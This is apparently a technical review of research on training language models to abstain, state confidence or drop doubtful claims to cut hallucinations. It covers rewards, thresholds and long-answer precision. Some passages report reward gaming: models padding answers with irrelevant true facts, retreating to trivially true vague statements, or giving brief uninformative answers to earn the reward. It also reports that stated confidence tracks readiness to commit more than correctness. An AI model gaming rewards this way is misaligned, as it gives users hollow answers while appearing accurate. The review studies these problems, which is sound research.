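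This is the most direct comparison of the two approaches. It is strong evidence that a mandatory report avoids collapse, but weaker evidence that the reported confidence can be used to decide which answers to withhold. A model with 94% accuracy that stated 94% for every answer would also have a Brier score of about 0.05, and one with 69% accuracy that always stated 69% would score 0.21. The mixture was also designed to make abstention training fail, so the comparison provides little evidence about cases where that training works.

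The confidence scores in this experiment came from a linear probe, a small classifier trained on the model's internal state after it has read the question. The models never stated their confidence in words. Che and colleagues note that this alternative is untested and cite a reason to doubt it.

### Does stated confidence measure correctness?

Kumaran (2026) raises the doubt in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*. Four models, including GPT-4o and Gemma 4 31B, answered multiple-choice questions and rated their confidence. Later, each model received its answer again and chose whether to show it to a fictitious user or replace it with "I don't know". The models hadn't been told about this second step when they gave their ratings.

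Stated confidence ranked correct answers above wrong ones in only 51% to 68% of pairs. It was better at predicting which answers the model would later stand behind, by a median of 13 percentage points for verbal ratings and 20 for ratings from 0 to 100. The probabilities the models gave the answer options ranked correct answers above wrong ones in 62% to 80% of pairs, and predicted the later decision about equally well.

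An innocent explanation is that the model decides whether to commit by checking its own confidence against a threshold. Confidence would then predict the decision well even if it were simply a noisy estimate of correctness. Kumaran tested this by removing the part of stated confidence that the option probabilities could account for. The remainder still predicted the model's decision, but it predicted correctness little better than chance. In Gemma 4, altering the internal activity associated with stated confidence also changed how often the model later abstained. Stated confidence thus seems to contain something like readiness to commit, so a threshold on it would partly select the answers a model is inclined to defend.

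These models were only prompted to report confidence, whereas RLCR penalises every report that turns out to be wrong. Training of this kind raised the share of correctly ranked pairs from 54% to 69% on HotpotQA, so it can make stated confidence follow correctness more closely. It hasn't been shown to stop stated confidence from being tied to commitment. Running the two-stage test on an RLCR-trained model would show whether it does. In the meantime, a developer can apply the threshold to a probe or to token probabilities, which don't depend on the confidence the model reports.

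### Who sets the threshold, and what does the user see?

If a model only reports its confidence, someone must choose a separate rule for when it abstains. When the reported confidence is accurate, Chow's rule gives the threshold, and users who weigh errors differently can share one model, whereas *Honesty over Accuracy* trained a new model for each penalty. But on a new kind of question, answers given with 75% confidence may not be correct 75% of the time, as the SimpleQA results show. Geifman and El-Yaniv's method doesn't rely on the stated number, but it needs labelled examples from the same subject, and it can't correct confidence reports that do a poor job of ranking right answers above wrong ones.

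The most basic objection is that the model still produces the unwarranted answer. If a user asks for a birthday that was never recorded, the model is supposed to name a date and add that the date is almost certainly wrong. If the interface displays both, the user may remember the date and forget the warning, or copy the date without the warning. If the developer releases the model's weights, others can run it without a confidence threshold for withholding answers, whereas a model trained to say "I don't know" would still abstain.

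Enforcing the threshold before displaying anything removes much of this risk but slows the response. RLCR puts the confidence after the answer and the analysis, so the system has to hold the answer back until the model has finished. A probe like the one Che and colleagues used reads the model's state before the answer begins, so the system could abstain without writing an answer first. Some users will want the guess anyway. A librarian tracing an obscure birthday can check a date marked "10% likely" against the parish register, and would learn less from "I don't know".

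## Can one model adjust to an error cost stated in the prompt?

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, asked ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek what "PGGB" stands for, and each gave a different made-up expansion. This kind of mistake does little harm, but a made-up weight limit for a lift could injure people. A model trained with a fixed error penalty uses the same confidence threshold for both questions, so it is likely to be too cautious about the acronym or too ready to answer about the lift.

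Developers could put the cost of an error in the prompt and let the model decide whether to answer. Alternatively, they could train a separate model for each penalty, or have one model report its confidence and let an outside rule decide. The prompt can include a confidence target, which tells the model to answer only if it is, say, 75% sure. It can also include what Kalai and colleagues call an open rubric, which gives the scoring rule along with the question. In their example, "correct answers receive 1 and incorrect answers receive −1", so the model should abstain if it is less than 50% likely to be right. When errors cost nothing, the rubric tells the model to make its best guess.

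### Frontier models on SimpleQA

Kalai and colleagues tested whether an open rubric would make developers more willing to adopt a method that reduces hallucinations. They ran four frontier models from late 2025 on the 4,326 factual questions in SimpleQA. The method was a consistency check in which the model answers a question twice, then judges whether its two answers agree. If they do, the system gives the first answer. Otherwise, it abstains.

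Each cell below shows a model's average score per question, first without the rubric in the prompt and then with it. The net score subtracts one point for each error (λ = 1).

| Model | Accuracy, no rubric | Net score, no rubric | Accuracy, open rubric | Net score, open rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
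| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

Without a rubric, the check cut Gemini's errors from 28% of questions to 9% but lowered its accuracy from 71% to 61%, so a developer who compares models by accuracy would reject the check. With an open rubric, the check raised every model's score under both scoring rules.

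The check also raised net scores when the prompt contained no rubric, so it would have helped even if the penalty had been hidden. Stating the rubric mattered when errors carried no penalty, because it made clear that the models should always guess. The researchers therefore changed the check to pick the better of the two answers instead of abstaining. The small gains in accuracy come from this changed procedure, which takes three model calls per question instead of one.

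Even without the check, stating the penalty in the prompt raised Grok's net score from 0.02 to 0.22 and GPT-5's from 0.05 to 0.18. The models generally abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but not enough. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by never answering.

In a new SimpleQA comparison with o4-mini, GPT-5-mini mostly stopped abstaining when told to guess. Without a rubric, it again abstained far more often than o4-mini (63.2% against 2.6%) and got fewer questions right (16.0% against 20.6%). When the prompt told both models to guess, GPT-5-mini abstained on only 1.5% of questions and got more right than o4-mini (21.8% against 20.2%). It answered another 61.7% of the questions and gained 5.8 points of accuracy, so only about 9% of its extra guesses were right. It therefore had good reason to abstain on those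 questions when it wasn't told to guess.

### Why other studies found models unresponsive

*Honesty over Accuracy* reports a much weaker response. It tested 11 models on questions from GSM8K, MedQA and GPQA. A wrong answer lost 1, 5, 25 or 100 points, and "I don't know" scored 0. The prompt asked for the answer that would maximise the expected reward.

The models typically abstained less than 1% of the time on GSM8K and never abstained in about 70,000 responses on MedQA. Their error rates on MedQA ranged from 6% to 36%. At a penalty of 25 per wrong answer, even a model with 94 right answers and 6 wrong ones would score −56, so each model would have scored higher by abstaining on every question.

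On GPQA's graduate-level science questions, however, GPT-4o's abstention rate rose from 4.9% when the prompt mentioned no penalty to 20.8% at a penalty of 100, and DeepSeek-Chat's rose from 1.6% to 10.9%. These models may respond to a penalty mainly when a question is hard enough for them to detect their own uncertainty.

Even the errors on easy questions are sometimes debatable. In one GSM8K problem, Adrien earns $40,000, 30% more than Lylah, and both salaries then rise, his by 40%. DeepSeek-V3 identified that the problem doesn't give the size of Lylah's raise and drafted "I don't know", but then answered $99,076.92. *Honesty over Accuracy* presents this as a wrong answer given despite recognised uncertainty. Yet if both salaries rose by 40%, their combined salary is $56,000 plus $43,077, which matches the model's answer, so the mistake may be in the answer key.

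The four frontier models tested on SimpleQA were also newer than most of these 11 and faced more obscure questions. The wording differed too, since the SimpleQA rubric gave partial credit for abstaining instead of deducting points for errors. The best policy is the same under both schemes, but models may respond to them differently.

Zong and colleagues varied the wording of the prompt while keeping the model and the questions fixed. They asked GPT-5 mini questions from PopQA and told it how many points it would get for a correct answer, a wrong answer and an abstention. Whenever it abstained, they made it guess so they could count the wrong answers it had withheld and the correct ones it had given up. The table adds the threshold that each set of points implies.

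| Points for correct / wrong / abstaining | Answering threshold | Potential errors withheld | Potential correct answers given | Wrong share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 / −1 / +0.4 | 70% | 48.1% | 90.0% | 41.8% |
| +100 / −1 / +0.4 | 1.4% | 40.0% | 94.2% | 44.5% |
| +1 / −100 / +0.4 | 99.4% | 47.4% | 90.6% | 42.5% |
| +1 / −1 / +40 | never answer | 77.6% | 67.7% | 28.5% |

Raising the penalty from 1 to 100 had almost no effect, which agrees with *Honesty over Accuracy*. Raising the credit for abstaining made the model much more cautious, which fits the response to the SimpleQA rubric. When abstaining earned 40 points and a correct answer only 1, the model should never have answered, but it still gave two-thirds of the correct answers it could have given. The large credit seems to have made it more cautious in general, without the model calculating the threshold.

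However, Kalai and colleagues also tried error penalties in a small test and found that they performed similarly to abstention credits. Their sample instruction includes the threshold, so the model doesn't have to calculate it, which may explain why the form of the reward mattered less.

I-CALM, the full prompt that Zong and colleagues propose, also asks for a confidence rating and adds principles such as "Do not make assumptions without evidence." With the points in the first row, GPT-5 mini answered 56% of the questions and got 36% of those wrong. Without special instructions, it answered 97% and got 53% of those wrong. But ranking answers by stated confidence and keeping the same number as I-CALM gave a slightly lower error rate of 32%. I-CALM had a lower error rate than this ranking on the other two models, by about one percentage point for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite and six for Llama-3-8B.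 For these two, adding the principles helped more than adding the credit for abstaining.

### Training a single model with many thresholds

If prompting alone gives poor control, a developer can include different thresholds in training. Wu and colleagues tried this before they turned to confidence reports, putting a random threshold p in the prompt and setting the error penalty to match, at p/(1 − p). After training with GRPO, the model's hallucination rate hardly changed with the threshold, which they attributed to noise from training on many thresholds at once. When He and colleagues repeated the experiment, the model abstained about equally often at targets of 10%, 50% and 90%.

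*Honesty over Accuracy* describes a similar attempt on competition mathematics, with the penalty drawn from 0, 1, 2, 5 and 10. The model's abstention rate rose by only 8 percentage points as the stated penalty increased from 0 to 10, compared with a difference of 34 points between models trained separately for each penalty. A model trained with a constant penalty of 3.6, the average of the five, did slightly better than the model trained on all five. The researchers suspect that the changing penalty acted partly as noise in the reward during training.

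According to He and colleagues, *Honesty over Accuracy* argues that a single model lacks the capacity to serve every attitude to risk. The current version of that paper claims less, calling such a model an "open optimization problem". He and colleagues argue that the training method was at fault, and they propose RLEC (Reinforcement Learning with Explicit Confidence Targets), which makes three changes.

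GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which removes the effect of the penalty's size in any group with only two reward values. Sampling 16 responses per question instead of 8 didn't solve this, because groups with all three outcomes remained too rare. RLEC drops the division, so a wrong answer counts for more when the target is high.

The penalty is 9 at a target of 90% and 99 at a target of 99%, so questions with high targets can dominate training and make it unstable. RLEC therefore multiplies all the rewards for a question by (1 − p)ᵇ, where a larger b shrinks the rewards at high targets. The answering threshold is still p, because the factor is the same for correct answers, errors and abstentions.

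RLEC also raises b steadily from 0 to 1 during training. The table gives the rewards for a correct answer and an error at b = 0 and b = 1. An abstention always earns 0.

| Confidence target p | Correct / wrong at the start (b = 0) | Correct / wrong at the end (b = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | +1 / −0.11 | +0.9 / −0.1 |
| 50% | +1 / −1 | +0.5 / −0.5 |
| 90% | +1 / −9 | +0.1 / −0.9 |

When b is 1, a correct answer scores 1 point more than an error at every target, so a group with only those two outcomes provides no information about the target. A model trained with b fixed at 1 failed to distinguish targets. With b fixed at 0, the model learned to distinguish them early, but its abstention rate swung sharply.

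The evidence for removing the division is the strongest, because putting it back made the model insensitive to the target again. The evidence for the schedule is weaker, because a model trained with b fixed at 0.5 did slightly better on a score that rewards correct answers and penalises errors according to the target, though it was slightly less accurate when it had to answer every question. Each setting had only one training run, so chance could explain either of these small differences.

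The division also can't explain the weak response in *Honesty over Accuracy*, which used a variant of GRPO that omits the division. The response may have been weak because the model trained for only 150 steps. RLEC's settings imply nearly 600, and its abstention rate at the 90% target separated from the others only around the middle of training. The prompts also differed, since those in *Honesty over Accuracy* stated a penalty and RLEC's stated a confidence level.

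### How close RLEC comes to its targets

He and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 15,000 mathematics problems and 15,000 HotpotQA questions, with targets from 0 to 90%, and tested it on eight question sets. As the target rose from 10% to 90%, abstention rose from about 19% to 49% and selective accuracy from about 68% to 81%. Models trained with an accuracy-only reward, with a fixed ternary reward or by Wu and colleagues' method hardly changed. With a target of 0, which required it to answer, the RLEC model was right on 57.4% of the questions, compared with 58.2% for the model trained only for accuracy.

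One model can therefore learn to respond to a stated threshold, but 81% of its answers were correct when the prompt requested 90%. With the matching penalty of 9 points per error, its 41 correct answers and 10 errors per 100 questions would score about −50, so it would have done better by never answering.

Results also vary widely between subjects, which the average does not show. The table gives the model's accuracy when it must answer every question, and the average shortfall of its selective accuracy from the target, in percentage points, over ten targets from 0 to 90%. A target the model meets or exceeds counts as a shortfall of zero. The larger model is Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base.

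| Question set | Accuracy, 4B | Average shortfall, 4B | Accuracy, 30B | Average shortfall, 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 92.2% | 0.0 | 94.8% | 0.0 |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 70.5% | 0.0 | 78.6% | 0.3 |
| AIME 2024 (harder competition problems) | 19.8% | 9.0 | 27.3% | 0.0 |
| HotpotQA (facts from given paragraphs) | 67.6% | 1.0 | 66.6% | 0.9 |
| MMLU-Pro (science) | 67.4% | 1.5 | 76.7% | 0.2 |
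| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 36.2% | 15.7 | 47.1% | 7.2 |
| AA-Omniscience (facts from many fields) | 14.2% | 25.9 | 20.0% | 20.9 |
| SimpleQA-Verified (obscure facts) | 4.8% | 38.1 | 8.3% | 36.8 |

The larger model came close to its targets in mathematics, even on AIME, where it could solve only about a quarter of the problems, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the failures. On SimpleQA-Verified, a shortfall of 36.8 points implies that only about 9% of the answers it chose to give were right, hardly more than the 8.3% it got right when it answered everything. It abstained on many of these questions, but it had almost no ability to pick out the ones it would get wrong.

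The training data may be the reason, since neither the mathematics problems nor the HotpotQA questions, which come with paragraphs to read, give a model much practice at judging whether it remembers an isolated fact. When He and colleagues pooled all the questions, the 30-billion-parameter model fell short by only 0.1 points on average, because its surplus accuracy on easy sets made up for its errors elsewhere. That surplus does not help someone who asks only about obscure facts.

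He and colleagues also compared RLEC with RLCR, which trains a model to report its confidence. They withheld RLCR's answers when the stated confidence was below the target. At 30 billion parameters, RLEC had the higher overall score, but each method scored higher on four of the eight sets. RLEC's largest advantages were on the two sets that test recall of facts from memory, where both methods scored below zero and RLEC lost fewer points by abstaining more. When both methods answered the same share of questions, their error rates were similar.

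At 4 billion parameters, RLCR had the higher overall score, while RLEC had the smaller average shortfall, 1.3 points against 9.0. The difference in shortfall overstates RLEC's advantage because the researchers count a model that gives no answers as having an accuracy of 0%. A model that meets every other target but answers nothing at the 90% target therefore has an average shortfall of exactly 9 points. RLCR had this value on four question sets and overall, probably only because it never reported a confidence of 90% there. RLEC's 9.0 on AIME may have the same explanation.

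RLEC gives finer control than RLCR, which reported confidence only in steps of 10 percentage points, so raising its cut-off from 81% to 89% would change nothing. He et al. tested RLEC on AIME problems from 2024 and 2025, with targets one percentage point apart and 1,024 samples per target. Abstention rose steadily with the target, apart from small fluctuations, up to a target of 95%, which was beyond the range used in training. At low targets, the model withheld many wrong answers but almost no correct ones.

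### What if nobody states a threshold?

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that "users rarely specify a confidence threshold in real-world prompts". Someone who asks about the weight limit of a lift doesn't add that a wrong answer should lose nine times as many points as a correct one earns. A company that builds a medical or engineering service on a model could add a threshold to every question, but a single threshold would not suit a general chatbot, because the same person may ask it about the weight limit of a lift and the meaning of an acronym, and an error about the lift could do much more harm.

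This objection is less serious for benchmarks, because whoever writes the test can also write the rubric. But a benchmark that always states the rubric would miss differences in how models behave without one. When the prompt told GPT-5-mini and o4-mini to guess, their accuracy differed by less than two points. Without a rubric, o4-mini gave almost four times as many wrong answers as GPT-5-mini.

Kalai and colleagues suggest that tests without a stated rubric could measure whether a model can judge how serious an error would be. The grader would penalise an invented weight limit more heavily than an invented acronym, and the model would have to infer this from the question. Someone must still decide how much worse one error is than the other, which Kalai and colleagues acknowledge is difficult.

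The RLEC prompt always contained a target, so the experiments don't show how the model behaves when the user leaves it out. A developer could also train on questions with no target and score them with a default penalty, but would still have to choose a single λ for everyone who doesn't state a preference.

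## How do the two signals work in long answers with many claims?

The rewards in the earlier sections grade a whole response as correct, wrong or withheld. A long answer may not fit any of these grades. A biography, for example, can state a true birthplace and a false date and leave out a marriage. Researchers therefore split long answers into atomic claims, which each express one fact, and check each claim separately. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) gives the example "Amelia Earhart was an American aviator born on July 24, 1897", which makes separate claims about her nationality, profession and date of birth.

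Programs do this work during training. In FActScore, one language model extracts the claims and another checks whether Wikipedia supports each of them. VeriScore, a later program, extracts only verifiable claims and looks for evidence with Google Search. Two measures then describe the answer, as Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, define them:

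precision = true claims in the answer / all claims in the answer

recall = relevant true facts in the answer / all relevant true facts

Studies of long answers usually report the hallucination rate as one minus precision, so in this section the rate is a share of claims rather than of questions.

Measuring precision requires only the answer and some evidence, while measuring recall requires a list of every relevant fact, which nobody has for a request such as "Tell me about Amelia Earhart". VeriScore replaces the length of that list with a constant, the median number of claims extracted for the dataset. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, object that recall can then exceed 100%, and they report the number of supported claims instead.

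### Why leaving claims out raises the score

Suppose a model's answer makes 20 claims, 15 of them true, and a complete answer would contain 30 facts. The model then drops the eight claims it rates least likely to be true, five of them false and three true.

| | All 20 claims | After dropping 8 |
|---|---|---|
| True claims | 15 | 12 |
| False claims | 5 | 0 |
| Precision | 75% | 100% |
| Recall | 50% | 40% |
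| True minus false claims | 10 | 12 |

A reward that counts true claims resembles the accuracy-only reward for short answers. It falls from 15 to 12 for the shorter answer, and it encourages padding because any extra claim with some chance of being true raises it on average. Precision also depends only on which claims are correct, but it rewards the shorter answer because an omitted claim counts in neither the numerator nor the denominator. A model can therefore abstain on a fact by not mentioning it, without the omission counting as an error, so the contrast between the two signals is weaker here than in short answers.

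Rewarding precision discourages doubtful claims more than an ordinary error penalty does. If an answer has N claims and precision P, adding a claim with probability q of being true gives an expected precision of (NP + q)/(N + 1), which is higher than P only if q is above P. The threshold for including a claim thus rises as the answer improves, and a model maximizes expected precision by stating only the fact it is most certain of. If each true claim instead earns one point and each false one loses λ points, the threshold stays at λ/(1 + λ). Dropping the eight claims then raises the score only if λ is above 3/5, because it removes three true claims and five false ones.

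### Preference tuning

Early factuality training compared pairs of answers by their precision. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, sampled several answers to each prompt, scored them with FActScore and marked the more precise answer in each pair as preferred. They then trained the model with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the other while limiting how far the model moves from its starting point.

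Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, this method raised the average number of true claims in Llama-2-7B's biographies from 12.2 to 17.1 and cut false ones from 5.2 to 2.0. On medical questions, true claims rose from 11.8 to 12.5 and false ones fell from 6.8 to 3.5. True claims increased even though nothing in the preference score discouraged short answers. The prompts concerned well-known people and common medical conditions, so the models may have known enough true facts to replace the false ones. Human checkers confirmed that precision also improved for an older Llama model, from 58% to 85% on biographies.

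Tian and colleagues also tried scoring claims without reference texts. They turned each claim into a question, sampled 20 answers from a model and used the share that agreed with the most common answer as the claim's score. With the older model, this cut false claims in biographies from 12.2 to 2.9, but true claims also fell, from 13.8 to 10.6. On medical questions, false claims rose slightly. Like other consistency checks, this method gives high scores to mistakes that the model repeats.

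*FLAME* (2024) examined where the preferred answers should come from. When the researchers ranked a model's own biographies with FActScore, DPO made the model more factual. When they instead preferred biographies the model had written using retrieved documents, it hallucinated more than a counterpart trained only with supervised fine-tuning, even though the preferred biographies were more accurate. As with supervised fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts, this training probably encouraged the model to give details it could not recall unaided.

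### Adding relevance to the reward

DPO learns from pairs collected beforehand, whereas reinforcement learning scores new answers as the model changes. It also gives the model more opportunity to exploit weaknesses in the score. Chen and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a model recites the same accurate encyclopedia article in reply to every question. Their reward combines three terms:

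F/(T + 1) + a × log(1 + F) + b × (1 if a judge prefers the answer, otherwise 0)

Here F is the number of supported claims and T is the total number of claims. The first term is close to precision, the second rewards detail, and the third rewards relevance and general quality. The judge is a language model that compares the answer with one from the original model. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with GRPO, without dividing by the standard deviation, and averaged the results over six sets of questions. The last column shows how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

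| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Preferred to original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (a = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (a = 0.01) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (a = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

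Chen and colleagues warn that rewarding precision alone leads to short answers, but in this comparison it increased the number of supported claims. The 1 added to the denominator may have helped, because a single true claim scores only 1/2, while ten score 10/11. The problem was that answers included irrelevant facts. In an early experiment, a model asked "Who is Leon Wildes?" said that he was an immigration attorney, then added a long list of correct facts about immigration law. Rewarding detail made this worse, which is why the version with the highest precision and many supported claims was the least popular.

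The paper's main model was trained with rewards for precision and relevance but not for detail. It made more supported claims than the original model and about half as many unsupported ones. DPO reached almost the same precision, 67.8%, but GPT-4o rated its answers better only 37.8% of the time. The researchers used automated graders for both the training reward and the evaluation, with different models for each, and no humans checked the results.

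The paper also provides some evidence of how reinforcement learning that rewards correctness on other tasks affects long answers. The reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B scored 10 and 13 points lower on precision than the comparable non-reasoning models, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5-32B respectively. Chen and colleagues suggest that training on mathematics and code neglected factuality. QwQ-32B made more supported claims and more false ones than its counterpart, which resembles guessing, but DeepSeek-R1 made fewer supported claims than its counterpart. The models differ in too many ways for the comparison to isolate the effect of the reward.

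### One reward for an answer without contradictions

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* uses a simpler reward. A verifier compares the whole answer with retrieved web documents and gives 1 if it finds no contradiction and 0 otherwise. An answer with one false claim therefore scores the same as an answer with ten. Abstaining earns a reward of 1, as it does on short questions.

This reward favours shorter answers even when their expected precision is no higher. Suppose each claim independently has a 95% chance of being true. An answer with 20 claims then has a 36% chance of containing no errors, and an answer with ten has a 60% chance, although expected precision is 95% for both.

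The KL penalty discourages short answers by keeping the trained model close to the original. In one comparison, the model could earn the reward with brief, uninformative answers when the penalty's coefficient was 0.001, but a coefficient of 0.003 prevented this. The main run with Qwen3-8B used 0.001 without the same loss of quality, so developers may have to find a safe value for each model. The researchers also stopped training if performance on any of ten general benchmarks fell by more than 10%.

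With these guards, the number of claims in Qwen3-8B's biographies fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6. The model dropped about 16 false claims and 0.2 true ones, a much better trade-off than in the 20-claim example. Its average hallucination rate in biographies fell from 76.2% to 45.8%, which is still high. Its score on AlpacaEval, where a language model compares answers to general requests, barely changed (54.7 to 53.9).

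A reward based on VeriScore lowered the biography hallucination rate to 51.7% but also lowered the AlpacaEval score to 42.2. The researchers found that this model added irrelevant facts and resorted to general statements that were trivially true. That comparison does not test the relevance term that Chen and colleagues added to prevent such behaviour. The contradiction check passes false claims that the retrieved documents do not discuss.

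### A checklist of facts the model can produce

Li and colleagues address omission directly. Before training, they sample eight answers to each question from the base model, extract the claims and check them against Wikipedia. They keep the supported claims, remove duplicates and unimportant ones, and use the rest as a checklist of facts that the model can state. They also train a small model to predict whether a claim is true, so the main training needs no searches.

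The reward has three factual parts. Recall is the share of checklist facts that the answer states correctly. Of the checklist facts that the answer either states or contradicts, checklist precision is the share it states correctly. Truthfulness is the average predicted score of all claims, including those outside the checklist. Smaller terms reward general quality and penalise excessive length. The table shows how the weights affected Qwen2.5-14B. Its recall and precision figures come from LongWiki, a set of questions based on Wikipedia, with 32 claims as the target for recall. The last column comes from LongFact, another set of long-answer questions.

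| Weights: recall / checklist precision / truthfulness | Recall | Precision | Preferred to original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 66.1% | 43.5% | – |
| 1/3, 2/3, 0 | 67.8% | 42.4% | 95.0% |
| 1/4, 1/4, 1/2 | 68.1% | 55.2% | 94.6% |
| 0, 1/3, 2/3 | 43.4% | 67.9% | 49.2% |
| 0, 0, 1 | 36.9% | 72.4% | 36.8% |

Training on truthfulness alone gave the highest precision and the lowest recall, as expected from the 20-claim example. Checklist precision did little to prevent the low recall, since it also ignores missing facts. Recall recovered only when the reward penalised leaving facts out. With weights of 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2, the model improved on the original model in both precision and recall.

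A simpler reward achieved part of this. Starting from a fine-tuned model, training with FActScore alone gave 47.2% recall and 64.7% precision on LongWiki. Adding a reward for the number of claims raised recall to 61.6% but lowered precision to 56.8%. The checklist method did better on both, with 66.3% recall and 59.7% precision, although FActScore alone still gave the most precise answers.

The checklist applies knowledge labelling to individual facts. It penalises the model for omitting facts it can produce, but not for omitting facts it has never stated. However, as with *REIN*'s rule for whole questions, a single correct sample can put a fact on the list even if the model usually gets it wrong. The recall reward may then encourage the model to state that fact, while the truthfulness reward discourages it.

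### Removing or marking the unreliable parts

Supervised fine-tuning can also teach a model to withhold part of an answer. In *High Accuracy, Less Talk (HALT)*, Franzmeyer, Sravankumar and colleagues (2026) build training answers from the model's own output. They sample an answer, split it into fragments and have a larger model, Llama3-405B, check the fragments against a reference. In a biography, one false claim does not invalidate the next, so the method deletes the false ones and keeps the rest. In a mathematical solution, later steps depend on earlier ones, so it cuts the answer at the first error and writes "Unsure from here".

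To control how cautious the model became, the researchers sampled five answers to each question and ranked them by the share of correct fragments. Building the training answer from a lower-ranked sample made the model more cautious. When they used the lowest-ranked samples, the trained model gave almost no complete or correct content, so they chose only from the top three.

At the most cautious setting, one Llama3-70B model trained on biographies, mathematics, medical questions and code had a precision of 87%, compared with 51% after ordinary fine-tuning. Its completeness, the share of the fragments needed for a full answer that it got right, was 25%. The 53% in the abstract is relative to ordinary fine-tuning, which implies that the ordinary model's completeness was about 47%. For a question that needs 20 fragments, these averages correspond to roughly nine correct and nine wrong fragments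 from the ordinary model, and five correct and fewer than one wrong from the cautious model. The cautious model therefore avoids about two errors for each correct fragment it loses.

Whether that is a good exchange depends on the task. In a test at a less cautious setting, GPT-5 preferred the HALT model's answers to the base model's 66% of the time for biographies, but only 42% to 45% of the time in the other three subjects. A biography can still be useful with a paragraph missing, but a program may not run if half its code is missing.

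*High Accuracy, Less Talk (HALT)* also tests a version that keeps the doubtful fragments and marks them "Uncertain". If readers ignore the marked parts, precision improves about as much as with deletion. If they use them, the answer is about as complete as after ordinary fine-tuning. Marking also shows readers where the model abstained, whereas someone reading a biography shortened by deletion cannot tell whether the model left out a marriage because its confidence was low or because it treated the detail as unimportant.

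HALT needs a separately trained model for each level of caution. *Factuality on Demand* (2026) instead fine-tunes one model on answers about 500 subjects, each paired with a target percentage of correct facts. A user can then state the target in the prompt. This percentage is the long-answer equivalent of a confidence target.

### Replacing a detail with a vaguer claim

A model that doubts Earhart's exact date of birth may still be sure of the year. Selective Abstraction, the method that Goren and colleagues propose, keeps the year. It works after the model has written its answer and requires no training:

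1. The model splits its answer into claims and rates its confidence in each.
2. For each claim below a chosen threshold, it writes a series of less specific versions, ending with no claim at all.
3. It rates these versions, and the system selects the most specific one above the threshold.
4. The model rewrites the answer with the selected versions.

To measure what the answer loses, Goren and colleagues estimate how far each claim narrows down the possibilities. If a claim is true of n out of N people, its information is

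I = 1 − log n / log N

The database Wikidata lists about 12.35 million people, of whom 20,313 were born in London and 135,340 in England. "Born in London" therefore has an information value of 0.39, "born in England" has 0.28, and "is a person" has 0. Coverage is the information in the revised answer divided by the information in the original answer, including the original's false claims.

If all 20 claims in the earlier example carry equal information, deleting eight leaves coverage at 60%, and replacing those eight with true claims that are half as informative leaves it at 80%. Precision is 100% in both cases.

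Goren and colleagues compared replacement with deletion for six open models, measuring risk as the share of unsupported claims. Replacement lowered the average area under the risk–coverage curve from 0.58 to 0.47 on biographies and from 0.31 to 0.26 on LongFact. Asking the models to be vaguer when unsure, or to revise their answers in one step, led to a risk about ten percentage points higher on average than replacement at the same coverage. The tests used only 36 biography prompts and 76 LongFact prompts, but replacement beat deletion for every model on both sets. The method depends on the models' stated confidence, which earlier sections showed to be an imperfect guide to correctness.

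### Is a vaguer claim an abstention?

A less specific true claim is better understood as a partial answer than as an abstention. If a user asks for someone's date of birth, "born in 1897" leaves out the day and month but still answers part of the question. A claim becomes an abstention when it conveys nothing the user asked for, such as "born on some day of the year."

The information measure places such answers between a full answer and silence. An exact birthday fits about 1 person in 365 and "in autumn" about 1 in 4, so the season carries log 4 / log 365, or 23%, of the information in the date. Suppose a true claim earns that share of a point, a false claim loses 1 point and an abstention earns 0. A model that is 90% sure of the season but can only guess the date would average about −0.98 by guessing the date and +0.11 by giving the season. If it were 80% sure of the date, giving the date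 would average 0.6. The season is worth stating only above 81% confidence, because it earns just 0.23 points if true and loses 1 point if false.

A reward that counts each supported claim equally cannot make this distinction. It gives "in autumn" the same credit as the exact date, which encourages the shift to trivially true statements seen in the VeriScore-trained model. Weighting claims by information would remove that incentive, but the reward would still need to measure relevance, since facts about immigration law can be highly informative without answering a question about Leon Wildes. It would also need something like the checklist to detect facts that the model knew and left out. Estimating information is also difficult because Wikidata's counts are incomplete, and for advice or an explanation there may be no obvious set of possibilities to count.

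## What do deployed models show about the benefits and costs of abstention?

In the training experiments, the researchers chose the reward and published it, but laboratories rarely disclose the rewards they use to train the models they sell. For example, *Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Nano Banana Pro boast best-in-class multimodal reasoning* lists Gemini 3 Pro's training methods as undisclosed. A commercial model that often says "I don't know" may do so because of an abstention-aware reward, knowledge labels, a hidden instruction or a better estimate of what it knows, and we can't tell which from its behaviour. Tests of deployed models can still show how many correct answers a cautious model gives up and how many errors it avoids.

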